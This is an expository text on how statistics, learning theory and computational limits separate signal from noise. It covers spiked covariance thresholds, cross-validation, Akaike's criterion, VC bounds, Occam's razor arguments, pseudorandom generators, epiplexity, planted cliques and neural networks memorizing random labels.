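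To test against chance, a statistician needs a null model, a mathematical description of what the data would look like if they were only noise. For a coin, the usual null model is a fair coin whose tosses don't affect one another. Such a coin lands heads 60 or more times in 100 tosses about 2.8% of the time. Many researchers count a result as signal if the null model would produce it less than 5% of the time, so they would call a coin biased if it landed heads 60 times.

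That reasoning fails when someone looks for many patterns at once. Among 250 fair coins, about seven will land heads 60 or more times in 100. A data set with 250 variables has 31,125 pairs. If a researcher tests every pair for a correlation at the 5% level, about 1,556 will pass even when all the variables are noise. The null model for a large data set therefore has to account for every test in the search.

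### Noise in 250 variables

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 samples of 250 variables, each with a mean of zero, such as the activity of 250 genes in 1,000 people. The sample covariance matrix is a 250-by-250 table of the average product of each pair of variables. Its eigenvectors are 250 perpendicular directions, each a weighted combination of the variables. The eigenvalue of a direction is the variance of the samples along it. In principal component analysis, researchers keep the few directions with the largest eigenvalues and discard the others as noise.

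If the variables are independent noise with a variance of 1, the true variance is 1 in every direction. The sample eigenvalues nevertheless spread out. With p variables, n samples, c = p/n and a noise variance of σ², nearly all of them fall between

σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)²

when p and n are large and c is at most 1, as Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, explain. Here c is 0.25, so the range runs from 0.25 to 2.25. A researcher who finds a direction with twice the average variance has found nothing that noise wouldn't produce.

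Now suppose that one direction is real and has a population variance of λ, while the variance in all the others is still 1. Baik and Silverstein, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, studied where the sample eigenvalues go in such cases. If λ is above 1 + √c, which here is 1.5, the largest sample eigenvalue leaves the noise range and settles near

λ(1 + c/(λ − 1)).

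If λ is 1.5 or less, it stays at the edge of the range. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) also gives a formula for the squared overlap between the direction the researcher finds and the real one, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For λ above the threshold it is

(1 − c/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(λ − 1)).

These formulas give the first three columns of the table. The last column is 1 plus λ − 1 times the overlap.

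| True variance λ | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Variance of new samples along the direction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5.31 | 0.93 | 4.71 |

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, sketch why there is a threshold. An eigenvalue s above the noise range must satisfy

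average of t/(s − t) = 1/(λ − 1)

where the average runs over all the noise eigenvalues t. The left side is largest when s is at the edge of the range, and it shrinks as s moves away. At the edge, 2.25, it equals 2. If λ is 1.4, the right side is 2.5, and no s outside the range can make the left side that large. If λ is 2, the right side is 1, and s = 2.5 solves the equation.

*High dimensional PCA* (2020) reports that, below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as it would for pure noise, so it cannot be used to detect the real direction. The cutoff is sharp only in the limit of large data sets. For fixed numbers of variables and samples, the probability of losing the real direction rises gradually as the noise gets stronger, according to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009).

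Much of the difficulty comes from having to search for the right direction. Someone who knew it before seeing the data could measure the variance along it. Under bell-curve noise alone, that measurement would have a standard error of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045, so a true variance of 1.4 would stand out by about nine standard errors. A researcher who has to search needs more data, because the threshold falls below 1.4 only when n exceeds 250/0.4², or about 1,563 samples.

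The noise range also depends on what the null model assumes. The simplest version assumes that the samples are independent, the noise is equally strong in every direction, and its variance is known. If that variance is really 1.2, the top of the range is 2.7, so an eigenvalue of 2.5 is within the range expected from noise. Bandeira and colleagues describe a method that doesn't assume a noise variance. The researcher shuffles each variable's values separately among the samples, which breaks the links between variables but leaves the values themselves unchanged. After many shuffles, the researcher keeps only the original eigenvalues that exceed the largest ones from the shuffled data.

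An eigenvalue that passes the test may still be of no interest. Sakuma and Valeau model data that also vary along unwanted directions, for instance because of faulty measurements. Such a direction can push an eigenvalue out of the noise range just as a direction of interest can. The test can show that chance didn't produce the pattern, but the researcher has to decide whether it is the one they were looking for.

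### Holding data back

A researcher also wants to know how much of a pattern will recur in new data. When λ is 2, the original samples have a variance of 2.50 along the direction the researcher finds, but new samples will have a variance of only 1.60 along it. The variance falls because the researcher chose the direction for its high variance in the original samples, and it lies about 39 degrees from the real one. When λ is 1.4, the variance falls from 2.25 to 1.00, the variance of pure noise in any direction.

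The simplest way to measure this loss is to hold back some of the data for testing. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small data set. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine of them and measures its error on the tenth. The researcher repeats this until each part has served once as the test, then averages the ten errors.

The fitting must not use the test data at any step. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University warn against rescaling the variables with averages from the whole data set, because this leaks information from the test data into the model. They also mention people who won prediction contests by working out what was in the test data.

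### Akaike's criterion

In the early 1970s, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate a model's error on new data without holding any back. Akaike's information criterion is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and L is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. If the errors follow a bell curve with known variance σ² and there are N data points, ranking models by AIC is the same as ranking them by

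mean squared error on the training data + 2kσ²/N.

For the student's ten measurements of a spring, this sum equals, on average, the error on new measurements at the same weights. That average is 0.8σ² + 0.4σ² = 1.2σ² for the straight line and 0 + 2σ² = 2σ² for the ninth-degree polynomial. An extra adjustable number improves the score only if it reduces the sum of squared misses by more than 2σ².

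In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's result to justify preferring simpler curves, which overfit less and so often predict better. This argument doesn't require nature to be simple. In one example, the true function was a wave and the learner had only two points. A constant predicted better than a straight line, although neither type of function could match the wave.

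There are reasonable alternatives to Akaike's penalty. If the true relation is a line, a useless x² term reduces the sum of squares by more than 2σ² about 16% of the time, and more data don't lower that rate. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2k with k ln N. With 1,000 data points, it accepts the useless term less than 1% of the time, but it is also more likely to reject a weak term that is real. A statistician choosing between them has to decide which mistake matters more.

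Forster and Sober also raised a puzzle about their own argument, which Sterkenburg (2026) discusses in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Suppose the student draws the ninth-degree curve through all ten points and then announces a family that contains only that curve. The family has no adjustable numbers, so there is no penalty, and the curve has no training error, so it scores better than the line. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantees apply to families chosen before the data come in. If the student had named that curve in advance, the measurements would almost certainly not have fallen on it.

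### A bound on every rule at once

Akaike's formula concerns an average over data sets, while statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis pioneered, gives guarantees for a single data set of a given size. Suppose each rule in a model class H is either right or wrong about each example, and the m training examples are independent draws from one source. A rule's training error is the share of these examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new one wrong.

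For a rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the two errors differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). A learner that chooses its rule after seeing the data needs protection against being misled by any rule in the class. The probability that at least one of |H| rules misleads it is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, or 2|H|e^(−2mε²). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses these two steps to prove the uniform convergence bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives

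|true error − training error| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

for every rule in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If a rule makes no training errors at all, a stronger bound applies. A rule whose true error is above ε gets m examples right by luck with probability at most e^(−mε), so with probability at least 1 − δ every rule that fits perfectly has a true error of at most ln(|H|/δ)/m. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

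| Number of rules in the class | Largest gap between training and true error | Largest true error of a rule that fits perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| 361 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| 130,321 | 0.088 | 0.015 |

The two larger numbers are the sizes of the classes of straight lines and of polynomials up to degree three in the modulo-19 problem. (That problem had only 19 inputs, which 1,000 examples would almost certainly cover, but the bounds also hold for classes of these sizes on much larger sets of inputs.) The bigger class has 361 times as many rules, but the bound on its gap is less than two percentage points higher because it depends on class size only through a logarithm. With the three examples in the original problem, the bound is above 1 for both classes, so it rules nothing out.

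The same formula applies to held-out data. If a researcher uses 1,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 models that are already fitted, the relevant class has 100 members and the gap is at most 0.064, no matter how large the classes those models came from. Ebtekar and colleagues note that held-out data can make any class effectively small in this way.

Most classes used in practice contain infinitely many rules, so theorists measure a class's capacity instead of counting its rules. The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen. A class has the uniform convergence property exactly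 when its VC dimension is finite, and the gap is then at most a constant times √((VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/m).

A model's capacity can differ greatly from its number of adjustable parameters. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points that they can label in every possible way as α varies.

### Simplicity as a means to an end

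An earlier paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023), uses these results to defend a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. In what Sterkenburg calls a means-ends argument, learners should want a guarantee that training error is close to true error and that the rule they choose is nearly the best in its class. They can have that guarantee only if the class has limited capacity, so they should keep the class simple.

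Simplicity here is a property of classes of rules. Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that a class of complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a class of simple ones if it has the same number of members. Sterkenburg sees this as an advantage, because whether an individual rule looks simple depends on the language that describes it, as with "green" and "grue", but a class has the same capacity whatever we call its members.

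Someone who always chose the simplest class would end up with a class containing a single rule, which leaves nothing to learn. People also often know too little about a problem to justify a small class. Sterkenburg (2026) therefore extends the argument to structural risk minimization, a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. The learner arranges a large class as a sequence of smaller ones and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It then chooses the rule with the lowest training error plus penalty, where the penalty is larger for classes with more capacity or less weight.

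We can apply this to the lines and the cubic polynomials, giving each class a weight of one half. The learner replaces δ with δ/2 in the bound for each class, so the penalties with 1,000 examples are 0.072 for a line and 0.090 for any other polynomial. It will choose a cubic only if the cubic's training error is at least 1.8 percentage points lower than the best line's. A learner that minimized training error over all 130,321 polynomials without a penalty would have a bound of 0.088. The penalty improves this guarantee to 0.072 if the best rule is a line and worsens it by only 0.002 otherwise.

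Sterkenburg argues that this trade is worth making even for someone with no opinion about whether the truth is simple. The possible gain grows with the number of classes. For a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, the bound for the 25th is a little over half what it would be without the penalty, and the bound for the last is about 2% worse. If the good rules are all in the last classes, this will probably be noticeable, because the learner will choose either a rule with a high training error from an early class or a rule from far along the sequence. Either result is a sign that the sequence suited the problem badly and that its designer should start again.

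The 2026 paper also proves that a learner can't get comparable guarantees for a class of infinite VC dimension just by minimizing training error. For any rule in the class and any large enough m, the proof uses 2m points that the class can label in every possible way. The source's label for each point matches the rule's prediction two thirds of the time. Most points in a sample of m will appear only once, and a learner that minimizes training error will copy their wrong labels. With probability above 1/45, its error will exceed the rule's by at least 1/48. Sterkenburg accepts that some other method, perhaps cross-validation, might offer similar guarantees without an explicit penalty, though the theory of cross-validation is less well understood.

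Critics reply that the preference is only as good as the ordering of the classes. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular facts about the subject, and that a sequence of curves works only if it matches those facts. Sterkenburg concedes that the guarantees are stronger when the sequence matches them. The means-ends argument gives a learner reason to adopt some ordering and penalize the later classes, but no reason to put straight lines first. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) goes further, arguing that the "simplicity" people attribute to interpolating models is a substantive assumption about which models are good.

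### Which class, and which source

In the arithmetic modulo 19, the 361 straight lines and the contrived class of 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b get the same bound of 0.069, even though one class may fit the true rule far better than the other. For example, let the true rule be f(x) = x, with all 19 inputs equally common. The line class contains this rule. Every rule in the other class differs from it by a cubic polynomial, which can be zero at no more than three inputs, so even the best of them is wrong at 16 of the 19.

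A learner with 1,000 examples would at least detect its mistake. The best rule in the contrived class has a true error of 84%, so by the bound its training error will almost certainly be above 77%. The data can therefore reveal a bad class, which is an advantage over relying on prior assumptions alone. But they don't show which class to try next, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a class that suits every problem. A researcher who keeps trying classes on the same data also has to count all of them in the bound, just as someone who tests 250 coins has to allow for the luckiest.

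Even with a well-chosen class, learning depends on the assumption that new data come from the same source as the old. Sterkenburg calls this a form of the assumption that nature is uniform, which brings back Hume's problem. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project in which a program learned to tell healthy tissue from diseased tissue in microscope images. It did very well in cross-validation but failed on new images. The pathologists had photographed the two groups in separate batches, with light from the left on the healthy samples and from the right on the diseased ones, and the program had learned to detect the direction of the light. A test against chance would not have helped, because the lighting really differed between the groups.

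A source can also change over time. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from Google searches, and it stopped working when the relation between searches and illness changed. Cross-validation within the old data couldn't have revealed this. Data from a later year or another hospital provide a much harder test, but the test covers only that year or hospital, and no such test made before time t could separate "green" from "grue".

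## The view that the learner's computing power draws the line

On this view, signal is the structure a learner can extract with the time and memory it has. Everything else is noise for that learner, even if a short program produced it, because testing whether data differ from chance takes computation, and some patterns can be detected only by computations too long for anyone to finish.

### Strings that pass for coin tosses

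A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string. The one in Jax, a machine learning library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output. The seed determines all of them, so at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings can appear. Someone with unlimited time could tell that a string came from the generator by trying every seed, but there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, too many to try in practice.

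A generator is secure if every efficient test accepts its output almost exactly as often as it accepts real coin tosses. The largest difference between the two rates is the advantage, ε. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

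If the generator is secure, no practical test will distinguish its output from noise. Holding data back doesn't help either, because a learner that has studied the first half of the string can only guess at the second half. But someone who has the seed can predict every bit. The string is therefore noise to the learner but not to the person with the seed, even if both want the same thing from it.

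### Usable information

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues built a limit on the learner into the measurement of information. They choose a family V of models that the learner can use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of log₂(1/probability) that any model in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the same minimum for models that ignore X. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

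For example, we can toss two fair coins and let Y be 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match. The mutual information between the coins and Y is one bit, because the coins determine Y. But if V contains only models that add up a separate score for each coin, none can beat guessing, so the usable information is zero. If we give the models a third input, which is 1 when both coins land heads and 0 otherwise, the usable information rises to one bit. In Shannon's theory this can't happen, because processing the coin results never adds information about Y.

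V-information limits which models the learner may use, but it leaves out the computation needed to find a good one. It also measures only how predictable Y becomes, not how much structure the learner had to absorb to predict it.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed a way to measure both in January 2026, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They take a two-part description and limit its running time. Let X be a random source of n-bit strings. Consider every program P that can draw samples and calculate the probability P(x) of any string x within T(n) steps, and let P* be the one that minimizes

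|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the source. The two parts of this minimum are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity measures structure, and time-bounded entropy measures noise. A fair coin has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A source that only repeats 01 has little of either. Epiplexity is high when the best program that runs in time is a long one. (Adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work, because a universal computer with a timer could then serve as the model for every string.)

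For a secure generator that stretches a random seed to n bits, and for learners limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c  and  S ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. If ε is one billionth, nε is only 0.001 for a million bits. The measures then compare as follows:

| Measure | Value for a 256-bit seed and a million output bits |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 256 bits, if different seeds give different strings |
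| Kolmogorov complexity | At most 256 bits plus the length of the generator |
| Time-bounded entropy | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Epiplexity | A small constant |

The proof turns any successful program into a test. Probabilities add up to 1, so a program can give a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings. A truly random string is one of these with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the generator's output were among them noticeably more often, the program could efficiently tell the two apart, which the generator's security rules out. The program therefore saves at least t bits on the output with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding this up over all values of t shows that no fast program saves more than about 1 + nε bits on average. A longer program can gain almost nothing, so the best program is short.

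The result depends on averaging over seeds. If X is the output of one particular seed, a program can contain that seed and reproduce the whole string quickly. Under the definition, the million bits then contain no noise, even though no efficient learner could have found the program. The definition accounts for a program's length and running time but not for the search that finds it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) makes a related point, calling epiplexity a static quantity that describes the available structure regardless of how learning is carried out. It proposes a separate measure of the irreversible cost of learning in a limited time.

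### Measuring epiplexity with neural networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Listing a network's adjustable numbers one by one could greatly overstate its structure, so they describe the training run that produced the network instead. They count the time for both training and use. For a network with N adjustable numbers, that is about 6N operations for each training token (a unit of data such as a character) and 2N for each token they then describe using the network.

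The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve. The network predicts each token before training on it, and its loss is log₂(1/probability) for the token that came. The estimate is

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)]

where zᵢ is a training token, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that token, and P_final is the finished network. This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 2 bits over the first million tokens and then stays at 2. The area is a triangle of 500,000 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on a simple repeating pattern it falls almost at once, so both give small estimates. The method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and doesn't guarantee that the implied program runs in time.

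The more rigorous method uses a teacher and a student. The teacher is a network that trains on the real data, and the student trains on tokens drawn from the teacher's predictions. Someone who holds a copy of the student already knows what it expects, so a sender needs to transmit only the difference. The average cost per token is close to

Σ t(z) log₂ [t(z)/s(z)]

where t and s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the teacher gives two possible tokens 90% and 10% and the student gives them 50% each, the cost is about 0.53 bits. Adding up the costs over the run, with a small overhead for each step, gives a working code for the student. This takes two to ten times as long as the first method. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets in much the same way.

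### What networks extracted from different data

Finzi and colleagues first tried cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns on or off to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and the data to be described contained 100 million tokens.

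With rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the networks soon made nearly perfect predictions, so the data had little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. With rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the data had substantial amounts of both. Kolmogorov complexity can't explain this difference, because the three rules are equally short.

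More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure a learner absorbs. In another experiment with rule 54, networks that made direct predictions 64 steps ahead absorbed more and more structure as their computing budgets grew. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning shortcuts, such as which moving patterns occur and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, networks that made the prediction in 16 stages did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be unusual in natural data.

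The order of the data also matters for a learner with limited time. In Shannon's theory, learning X then Y provides as much information as learning Y then X, but this symmetry fails for such a learner if one-way functions exist. For example, someone who sees two large primes can work out their product, but someone who sees the product first may be unable to predict the primes.

In a chess experiment, networks with up to 160 million adjustable numbers trained on up to five billion characters of games from the website Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by following the moves. The other gave the position first, so the network had to infer how the game might have reached it. The position-first version had more time-bounded entropy and more epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two versions were alike.

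After further training on 50,000 examples, the position-first network was about as good as the other network at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging how far ahead one side was, a task further removed from its original training. This fits the idea that networks learn skills that carry over to new kinds of data when they train on data with more epiplexity, though the advantage appeared on only one of the two tasks.

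Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small grayscale images, using up to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images contained the most total information. Over 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel.

For larger data sets they extrapolate from published curves of how a network's loss falls as its training data grow. When computing power is no longer the limit, the estimated epiplexity of D tokens is

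S = (β/(1 − β)) D₀^β D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to the curve. Their constants give these values for a trillion tokens:

| Data | Epiplexity, billion bits | Time-bounded entropy, billion bits | Epiplexity as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
| Images, as 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 4,800 | 0.3% |
| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 | 0.15% |

Text ranks first by a wide margin, but encoding images with learned codes nearly triples their figure. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these codes let the network focus on larger features. The ranking therefore depends on how people prepare the data as well as on what the data show.

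They also looked at an existing method that picks training text according to how fast the network's loss is falling on each kind. In earlier tests with a network of 1.3 billion parameters and 125 billion tokens, the method had done better than ordinary sampling on a set of seven tasks and on two other text collections. They found that the text it picked had higher epiplexity. Like the chess result, this is one comparison, and the selected text may have helped for other reasons.

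### A clique hidden in a random graph

Cryptographers design pseudorandom generators to be unpredictable, but limits on computing power can also hide a pattern that is easy to describe. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each pair among 10,000 people to decide whether the two know each other, then picks k people at random and makes them all know each other, forming a clique. The planted clique problem is to detect that a clique was added or to find its members.

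In a large random graph of n nodes, the biggest clique that arises by chance has close to 2 log₂ n members. For n = 10,000 this formula gives about 27, which is too high because the graph is too small for the formula to be accurate. The expected number of chance cliques with k members is C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes from n. That gives about 12 cliques of 21 nodes, 0.0025 of 22, and 2 × 10⁻²⁶ of 27. A clique of 27 could hardly be due to chance, but an exhaustive search for one would have to check about 9 × 10⁷⁹ groups.

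Faster methods look for side effects of the clique. A clique of 27 adds about 175 acquaintances to the total, which has a standard deviation of about 3,500, so judging by the total would be right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Another method looks at the largest eigenvalue of the table of acquaintances, but the clique pushes an eigenvalue out of the noise range only if its size, k, is above about √n, which is 100 here. A weak direction among the 250 variables fell below the same kind of threshold.

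Fast methods can now find cliques of fewer than 100 people. By 2015, a method that passes messages between nodes could find cliques of 0.61√n, or 61 people. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, reduced this to 0.33√n, or 33 people. For each of many small patterns of nodes, their method multiplies together a +1 for every link that is present and a −1 for every link that is missing. The product averages zero in a random graph but is always +1 inside a clique, so the sum over a great many patterns reveals the clique.

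Their results show how a learner can trade computing time for sensitivity. The running time is roughly n raised to the power in the table:

| Clique size | Power of n, earlier methods | Power of n, Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61√n | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.43√n | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.33√n | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.21√n | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.15√n | 4.00 | 3.25 |

These guarantees hold as n grows without limit, so they don't ensure success with 33 people among 10,000. In a graph that small, the last two rows would mean cliques of 21 and 15 people, which occur by chance anyway. The gap between what is detectable and what is practical is much clearer in a graph with a trillion nodes, where a clique of about 80 would be detectable in principle, while 0.33√n is 332,000.

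Nobody knows an efficient method for cliques that grow more slowly than √n. Researchers have found evidence that several broad families of algorithms, listed by Kunisky and Mao, fail in that range, but no one has proved that every efficient algorithm does. Widely used assumptions of this kind may turn out to be false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about 25 years old that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer.

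The planted clique conjecture and the security of pseudorandom generators are separate assumptions, which could hold even if the exponential time hypothesis is false. If someone found a fast way to detect small cliques, it would show that efficient learners could always have detected them and that researchers had been wrong about where the line was.

Limited memory can also keep a learner from finding a pattern. Suppose each example's label shows whether a secret subset of its n input bits contains an odd number of ones. A learner that can store about n² bits can work out the subset from roughly n examples by solving equations. In 2018, Ran Raz published a proof that a learner with much less memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

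### What epiplexity leaves open

Epiplexity still depends on the reference machine, because program length and running time do. Averaging over a source removes one weakness of earlier measures, because a program that copies out half of one particular string gains nothing on the source's other strings and so no longer ties with a sensible model. But when programs have nearly equal totals, a different machine can still change which one is selected, as with sophistication. In the experiments, the choice of network design has a similar effect.

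What the learner already has also matters. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets, where a risk model may learn about crises from simulated prices. The model can learn from the simulation because it receives only the prices and has to find its own description of them. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply.

The amount of structure also doesn't show what the structure is good for. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, demonstrate the problem for an approximation to epiplexity that other researchers designed for training image networks. The approximation scores how well spread out a network's internal description of an image looks to a simple fixed observer. Vivekananda and colleagues prove that two descriptions can have the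 same score even though one allows perfect classification and the other only chance-level classification.

They also trained networks on 1.28 million unlabeled photographs and tested how often a simple classifier could name a photograph's category from the network's description. Letting the observer see eight partly masked views instead of the whole image raised accuracy from 3.19% to 7.02%. A different objective made the descriptions much more predictable, cutting the observer's error on new images by 84% instead of 19%, but the classifier's accuracy was only 3.30%. These results concern the approximation, and all the accuracies are low. The theoretical point also applies to epiplexity. You can't tell from a program's length whether it describes the word in a recording or the speaker, so someone still has to name a target, as in the information bottleneck.

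Finally, the theory guarantees very little structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources of n-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. Their proof pairs random inputs with the outputs of a function that has a secret key. There are too few short programs to cover all the keys, so at least one key requires a longer program, but the proof doesn't identify which key.

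The estimate for text is 90 billion bits, and no proof so far rules out a far shorter program that would do as well in the same time. When time is unlimited, the program can be much shorter. In chess, a short program could play perfectly if it had time to search every line of play, whereas AlphaZero taught itself to play using a network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers.

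## Whether neural networks separate signal from noise by preferring simplicity

Neural networks often predict well even though their model class is large. A large network can fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would do no better than guessing on new examples, yet training usually finds one that does much better. A common explanation is that networks have a built-in preference for simple patterns, so they keep the regularities and treat the rest as noise. Researchers disagree about how much this explains. The preference may work because real data are simple, but unless someone can show that they are, it is one more assumption that happens to have worked.

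### Networks that can fit pure noise

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the error on small batches of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when no pattern links images to their labels. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. They then trained standard networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the true labels.

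| Network | Weights, millions | New photographs right after training on true labels | Random training labels fitted | New photographs right after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.6 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Alexnet | 1.4 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain layers | 1.7 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One plain layer | 1.2 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks memorized nearly every random label and then did no better on new photographs than the 10% accuracy of guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks learned the remaining signal but still fitted all the labels, including the random ones. Their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

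Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. The first d weights are chosen to turn each example into a different single number. The network then has n units, each with its own threshold and output weight, and one more unit switches on for each example in increasing order of these numbers. We can therefore set the output weights in the same order, using each one to give the next example its label without changing the earlier labels. For 50,000 color images of 32 × 32 pixels, about 103,000 weights are enough.

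These results rule out an explanation based on uniform convergence, because if training could reach only a small class of functions, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels. Explicit penalties on complexity don't explain the networks' accuracy on new photographs either. Inception got 89.1% of new photographs right when trained with a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped images, and 85.8% when trained without either.

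*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* makes the problem more general. Suppose one label in ten is wrong in both the training data and new data. Even the best possible rule has an error of 10% on new data. A network that interpolates has zero training error, so its generalization gap is at least ten percentage points, however many examples it gets. No valid bound on that gap can shrink toward zero as data accumulate.

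### Double descent

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that test error often follows a double-descent curve, both in neural networks and in methods based on decision trees. As capacity grows, the error falls, rises and falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Others had observed similar curves decades earlier. Alicia Curth and colleagues later argued that the usual U-shaped curve returns for several of these methods if one measures capacity by the effective number of parameters. They did not address deep networks.

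Linear regression shows where the second descent comes from. Suppose there are n training examples with p independent inputs, all following a bell curve with variance 1, and the noise in the labels has variance σ². If many sets of coefficients fit equally well, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The expected extra error that noise causes on new examples is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1.

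With 100 examples, this gives:

| Number of inputs | Extra error from noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With close to 100 inputs, the learner has almost no choice of fit and needs huge coefficients to match the noise. With 1,000 inputs, it can match the same noise with many small coefficients that have little effect on new examples. But it also spreads the signal across many coefficients, and on average recovers only n/p of each true coefficient, or a tenth with 1,000 inputs. The noise does little harm because the learner's predictions on new examples are close to zero.

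### Where the noise goes

For interpolation to work well, the learner has to keep the signal while spreading out the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. They assume that the data have high variance in a few directions and low variance in a great many others.

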